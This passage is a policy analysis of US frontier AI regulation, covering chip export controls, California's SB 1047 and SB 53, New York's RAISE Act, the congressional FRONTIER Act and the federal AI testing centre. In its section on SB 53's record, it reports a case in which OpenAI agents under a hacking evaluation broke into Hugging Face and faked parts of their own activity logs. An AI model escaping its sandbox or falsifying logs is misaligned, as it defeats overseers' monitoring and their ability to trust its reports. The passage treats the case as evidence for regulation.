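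Officials need foreign help to investigate such cases. An American inspector can't enter a data centre in Singapore without permission, and an American know-your-customer rule doesn't bind a foreign cloud company that owns its chips. The United States can make access a condition of selling chips, but buyers may resent it. Bernabei and colleagues reported that France's AI Commission complained that Biden's order reinforced American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. They expected countries building their own AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, to be wary of rules led by Washington. Region locking would strengthen the objection, because a foreign government could then switch off part of a country's computing capacity.

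An international body could share that power, but it would take time to create. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, and the speech that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It took four more years to negotiate the agency's statute and bring it into force. They conclude that the main constraint on compute regulation is political, not technical. That seems right for customer checks and location verification, but Ansari's survey suggests that the main constraint is technical for a treaty that needs tamper-resistant meters on every chip.

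The best argument that the United States can act without waiting for a treaty is that so few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominate advanced production. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced chips, and the most advanced factories need ASML's machines. A rule imposed on a handful of suppliers can reach buyers everywhere, and a location check built into a chip at the factory stays with it wherever it is shipped.

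This gives Washington real control over new chips, provided that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperate, but less over chips already sold or chips that China learns to make itself. Researchers disagree about how close China is to catching up. Some whom Ansari cites put it generations behind in key equipment, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's chip development, while very loose ones let smuggling continue.

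## California's rejected safety bill and the law that replaced it

In 2024 California's legislature tried to write a compute threshold into law. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, used the same threshold as President Biden's order, 10^26 FLOP, but imposed much heavier duties. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53.

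### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), addressed "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

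The rejected bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From January 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

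A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's audit rules and its yearly changes to the compute threshold. The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill also included a know-your-customer rule for large computing clusters and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

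Wiener had already made concessions by then. The first version relied on a "positive safety determination", which, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, meant a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to one. The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the duty to copies that the developer controls. Amendments in August 2024 also removed criminal penalties for perjury and replaced a proposed regulatory division with the smaller board.

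### The veto and the text

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the local news site Mission Local. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

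In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill's text partly supports this objection. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the $100 million cost threshold except for inflation adjustments, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. But the veto left the large models uncovered too, and SB 53 has a similar gap for smaller models.

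Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people use a system and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. The duties did apply to a model regardless of its use, but they concerned only critical harm, and a developer would have planned and tested for the model as a whole, not for each task. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no business has installed it in a sensitive setting.

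Newsom's demand for rules that follow the evidence and keep pace with the technology is the hardest to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill provided for yearly updates to the threshold, the audit rules and the state's guidance. The audit rules and guidance had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose work Newsom held up as an example. He could have objected more convincingly to the timing, because compulsory audits would have started in January 2026, a year before the state's rules for auditors were due.

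Supporters replied that most start-ups had nothing to fear, since few could spend $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. That answers the complaint about small companies fairly well, but their answer on open models is weaker. Although the shutdown amendment helped, a developer still had to take reasonable care over what others might do by modifying its model, even though it couldn't recall weights it had already published. The blogger thezvi described the required safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That description fits SB 53 better than SB 1047, which also let the state penalise a developer whose precautions were unreasonable.

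### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Wiener said in a podcast interview that the group included two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the two least controversial parts of the old bill, CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and waited for the group's findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out in June and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then added duties to the bill to disclose safety practices and report incidents.

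SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, but its main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When the bill passed, those developers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to San Francisco Public Press. The working group had advised against thresholds based on company size because small firms can build powerful models. Business groups quoted that advice in opposing the bill, citing DeepSeek.

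Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover subjects such as security, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models used only inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

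The law doesn't specify how good a framework must be, but a large developer must follow the one it publishes. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. They can also redact trade secrets, and San Francisco Public Press points out that the state has no power to inspect what they remove.

Whistleblower protection covers employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Wiener considers this a significant advance on existing law. But the protection is limited to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. For example, they removed contractors, which excluded the outside testers and auditors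 who may be first to see a problem.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report required information or breaks its own framework. This maximum is far below SB 1047's penalties, but the state can impose the fine before anyone is hurt. The table compares the two bills, using the text of SB 1047 and the analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

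| SB 1047 | Outcome | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Changed | 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million revenue |
| Yearly threshold updates by a state agency | Changed | Department of Technology recommends updates to the legislature |
| Safety plan that meets a standard of reasonable care | Changed | Published framework, with no set standard |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Disappeared | None |
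| Ability to shut a model down | Disappeared | None |
| Yearly outside audits | Disappeared | Developer describes its use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Changed | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Attorney general can see unredacted plans | Disappeared | Developer keeps an unredacted copy for five years |
| Board of Frontier Models | Disappeared | Existing state offices share the work |
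| Lawsuits, with penalties tied to training cost | Changed | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Identity checks on cluster customers | Disappeared | None |
| Whistleblower protection, including contractors | Changed | Safety employees only |
| CalCompute | Survived | Similar plan, still dependent on funding |

SB 53 lost some of these provisions only in its last weeks. A version from the summer of 2025 required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. An earlier draft had already replaced the shutdown requirement with a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut a model down. Amendments in late August and early September removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. When San Francisco Public Press asked who had made each edit, Wiener's staff said they could not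 answer.

### The record since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of what it requires was already common practice. Anthropic noted in its letter of support that it and several rivals already published safety policies and detailed reports on new models. The law makes these practices mandatory, but a company can still weaken its safety policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

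The first public accusation came in February, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public has little information about compliance because the state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints aren't due until January 2027.

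The Hugging Face break-in was the law's first big test. A state emergency official told the same hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
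3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is arguable under the law's wording because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to find out whether the agents would deceive it. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

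Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and the bill's text supports him. It counted a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. A lawyer for OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. The summer version of SB 53 was also broader than the final one, since it didn't require injury or death when someone stole or altered a model's weights. It's unclear whether that broader provision would have applied to agents breaking into another company.

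Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's yearly review concerns which models and developers it covers, not which incidents they must report, so the legislature would have to amend the definition of a reportable incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the hack. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

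The episode weakens the main argument for starting with disclosure, that it gives legislators evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) sets out that argument and defends SB 53 as a critical first step, but also calls on California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. In this case the evidence came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI chose to admit.

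### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It required developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, including some that had only increased the risk of serious harm. It also let state officials read most redacted passages. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

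### Why the second bill passed

SB 53 may have passed because transparency is easier to accept than liability or audits. Wiener suggested this when he described SB 1047 as a liability law, said "That didn't fly", and called SB 53 a transparency law. The best evidence is how the bill changed in the summer of 2025, while the governor, the companies and the political climate stayed much the same. Amendments removed the audits, even though Newsom's own experts had stressed independent evaluation, and kept the duty to publish a framework. But disclosure also met some resistance, and the final amendments made risk assessments of internally used models confidential and narrowed the incidents that companies must report.

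The votes fit the theory less well. SB 53 passed the Senate by 29 to 8, almost the same margin as SB 1047, and the Assembly by 57 to 7. Legislators had been willing to pass audits, a new board and lawsuits, but the governor vetoed them. In New York, too, the governor cut back what the legislature had passed. SB 53's lighter requirements therefore mattered mainly to Newsom, who also had other reasons to sign it. He had commissioned the report that Wiener based the bill on, and without federal legislation he could present California as the leader on AI safety.

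The general political climate is a less convincing explanation. Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, thought momentum had shifted away from people worried about safety over the previous six to twelve months, which should have made a second bill harder to pass.

Company support changed with SB 53, partly because of the bill's contents. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Google took no public position, and OpenAI argued that companies following federal or international frameworks should count as complying.

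The Assembly committee listed nine organisations that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended, compared with 165 recorded for SB 1047. The two counts may not be comparable, since the committee warned that some groups hadn't had time to update their positions, and one trade association can speak for many companies. Still, SB 53 gave several groups less reason to object. It dropped SB 1047's proposals to make cloud companies check their customers and to give developers of open models a general duty of care over modified copies.

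These explanations overlap too much to tell apart by comparing only two bills. OpenAI's request in August 2026 is a useful exception, because the text of SB 53 had not changed since the company opposed it, but the Hugging Face break-in had happened.

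## The 2026 bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have turned much of California's SB 53 into federal law and added compulsory audits. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. This preemption of state laws drew much of the opposition.

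### Why preemption became the price of a federal law

Congress can write a federal law as a floor, which states may build on, or as a ceiling, which they may not exceed. A company that offers the same model in all fifty states has an obvious interest in a ceiling, because state rules differ. For example, a developer has 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan argued for a single federal framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors of a second bill, introduced in July, said it would avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

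Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the transparency rules in the three state safety laws are so far substantially identical. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's usual deadline. Preemption would therefore do little to reduce companies' compliance burden under the existing frontier laws, and would benefit them more by protecting them from future state laws.

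Safety groups want to keep that possibility open. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that the draft would set a maximum level of protection instead of a minimum, and that states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The record on frontier AI supports him, since three states passed safety laws before Congress passed any.

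Earlier attempts at preemption had offered the states almost nothing in exchange. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in a budget bill. They shortened the ban to five years in negotiations, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

President Trump tried another route in December 2025, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI that SB 53 could conflict with.

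Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans who wanted preemption had to bargain for some Democratic votes. According to Bullock, Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban and then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had persuaded her to support a bill. Each gave up something important to reach a compromise.

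The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ARI began running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, a few days before the draft appeared. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

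The June draft also covered AI education, layoffs, cybersecurity and research. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The provisions had changed a good deal in seven weeks. The table compares the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) with the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

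| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Very large developer | No such tier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
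| Audits | Licensed auditor for every large developer | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed assessor as well for very large ones |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
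| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

Both versions apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Every developer of a model above the threshold would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, hire an auditor and register with the Under Secretary.

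The July bill's tiers depend on spending as well as revenue. A company with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count as large under the July bill but not under the June draft. A company that had spent the same amount but had no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties, although its models could be just as dangerous. The spending test would protect small firms even without the revenue test, because a small firm can't spend $1 billion.

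The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms when setting the thresholds, but such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

The bill's incident rules are stronger than California's, because a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Under them, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the federal government within three days of recognising it. The deadline is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could dispute whether agents that misbehave during a test are out of its control.

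The FRONTIER Act would also give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has no such standard, and Bullock cites xAI, which complied with it by publishing a bare-bones document. Under the federal bill, developers could still black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy.

### Two kinds of audit

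A yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted documents and talk to staff, though the developer could restrict note-taking and require the work to happen on its premises.

The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as employers do in New York City. The bill requires only that auditors follow "generally accepted" methods and have "demonstrated competence". The Illinois law, SB 315, uses almost the same words, and Bullock considers them too vague to guarantee a working system. He expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He proposes a federal agency that licenses auditors and writes detailed rules for them. The June draft would have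 done this for every large developer, but the July bill does it only for very large ones.

A very large developer would also need a licensed assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so that the company could not edit it first. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on the plan. A redacted version would become public within 30 days. These requirements are much closer to what Brundage and colleagues want than anything the companies have promised voluntarily.

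The assessor would judge precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so on a simple calculation the precautions are adequate, though few people would call that risk acceptable. No assessor can currently estimate either the benefits or the risk with much confidence. The Under Secretary could write stricter rules for how assessors work but would have to keep the statute's definition of adequate precautions.

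Bullock complained that the June draft punished companies for refusing to hire an auditor but did not clearly punish them for ignoring one. The July bill only partly fixes this. Its fines cover refusing access, missing deadlines and misleading the government, but it does not directly order companies to follow the assessor's recommendations. An assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. If a company's precautions are poor but the assessor finds no such risk, the main consequence for the company would be bad publicity.

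If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could claim damages from its assessor only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection might attract firms to a field with few qualified auditors, since one lawsuit could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill relies on licensing instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an assessor that approved inadequate precautions, unless the assessor had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

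### Emergency orders

On 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used export-control law to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He objects that officials had to improvise with powers meant for something else and gave the company no fair procedure, but he takes no position on whether the decision was wise.

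The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. The provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

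Anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. A company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

The same provision would bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the Fable decision would then be unlawful if the government gave that reason, though it might give another. How the power was used would also depend heavily on who held it. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

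### Which state laws would fall

The June draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It was unclear exactly which laws this covered. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office listed the three frontier safety laws, a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed to harder cases, such as state laws on chatbots. The draft let states regulate products that people use, but obeying a chatbot law might require a company to retrain its model, which counts as development. Bullock thought the phrase was new to federal preemption law, so courts would have no precedent to follow.

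He proposed a simpler exchange, in which each federal duty would replace only the matching state duty. He rated the draft's safety provisions as the best anyone had proposed at the federal level, but he thought the draft as written would do more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to his exchange. It would bar states from imposing transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, but only where those duties concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The California law on training data would apparently survive, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The bill drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers, but its text doesn't clearly override the state laws that protect them. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for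 breaking the federal rules.

The July bill's preemption is narrower in scope than the June draft's, but it would never expire. The June draft would have let states regulate again after three years unless Congress acted. Under the July bill, weak federal rules could stay in place indefinitely, and no state could strengthen them.

The wording also leaves a loophole that could help California. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. SB 53 already applies, so the state could argue that its obligations aren't new. A court would start with the text, although the sponsors clearly meant to override SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the July bill names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets.

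A second problem is that the bill gives no starting date for preemption, so it would presumably begin when the president signed the law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the main rules, and large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The licensed assessments would be due a year after the first assessor with room for a client got its licence, so probably in mid-2028 or later. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework requirement a year before the federal one applied. A single sentence delaying preemption until the federal duties began would solve this.

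The July bill also omits the funding in the June draft, which would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of the register, but it authorises no money for writing rules, licensing assessors or reading incident reports. Congress could fund this work separately, but an agency that has to request its budget every year is easier to weaken.

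### The Senate talks

In early September the Senate seemed likely to move first. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

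The senators had not published a text, but aides and a lobbyist described the bill's main terms to Reuters. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Like the House bills, the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

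These terms are closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. Senators from both parties were now discussing the stricter approach, after the Fable order and the Hugging Face break-in that summer.

The first disagreements were over how much power the government should have and who should test the models. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Her fellow Democrat Maria Cantwell, the party's leading member on the Commerce Committee, was not one of the three negotiators and raised her concerns publicly on X (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The committee, led by Cruz, would have to approve the bill, so a deal that Klobuchar accepted could still have faced opposition there if Cantwell objected.

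The president's position was also uncertain. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation in mid-September. A week later, Thune said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune wanted a deal, so he had a reason to be optimistic. Senators had little incentive to take a political risk for a bill the president might veto.

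### The coalition letter

On 16 September ARI (2026) and 19 other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum demands. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Among the individuals who signed was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. They asked for three things:

- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards.
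- Independent audits must be compulsory, and evaluators must examine models before companies release them or use them internally.
- Federal law must be a floor that states can add to.

The FRONTIER Act would meet the first demand only in part. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but each developer would still describe its own risk thresholds. On the second demand, the bill would make audits compulsory but wouldn't require a developer to wait for an assessor's approval before releasing a model. The bill would not meet the third demand at all.

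That last demand is politically the hardest to meet. If preemption is what persuades Republicans like Obernolte to accept federal oversight, a bill without it may lose their votes. The groups evidently judged that a weak federal law would be worse than none, since without one the states would keep their own laws. This makes sense for organisations that expect states to keep passing stronger laws, but less so if the main need is a regulator with national powers, which Bullock thinks only the federal government can provide and which would take years to build.

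### The election calendar

All members of the House and about a third of senators faced elections on 3 November. In election years, Congress spends much of the autumn away from Washington. Before the August break, Cruz had already cancelled one markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the elections. That day the Republican senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his short bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. Kennedy thought anything more ambitious would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the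 "lame duck" session between the elections and the start of the next Congress.

On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the text and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

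The House bill had also made little progress. The House sent it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the session ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will need a new number, new committee hearings and the support of whoever then runs those committees. The chip bills had a faster route because Congress could attach them to the annual defence bill. To use that route, the senators would first have had to agree on a text.

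## The search for an American AI regulator

Most of the bills in Congress depend on a federal body that can test models, read incident reports and judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. The closest the United States has is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. No statute created it, and it can't compel a developer to do anything. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing its reviews.

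### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The June draft of the House bill would have written it into law, according to the Washington Examiner. Without such a law, a later Commerce Secretary could close it.

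CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that the centre already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The tests mostly concern national security, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway doubts the centre's independence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

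The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The centre has also lost staff and leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director since then.

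The order to stop publishing came while the administration was implementing a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind it. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing them.

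By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. Control of the centre was also moving to the White House. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to help manage it. The White House now planned to have three of the centre's senior officials move there and report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked centre officials to report informally to a White House office.

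Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff will alter findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed the arrangement to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. All three accounts could be partly right. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

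### The unpublished review framework

The June order, Executive Order 14409, called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. In August, White House staff briefed selected companies on the finished framework and told them it would stay private.

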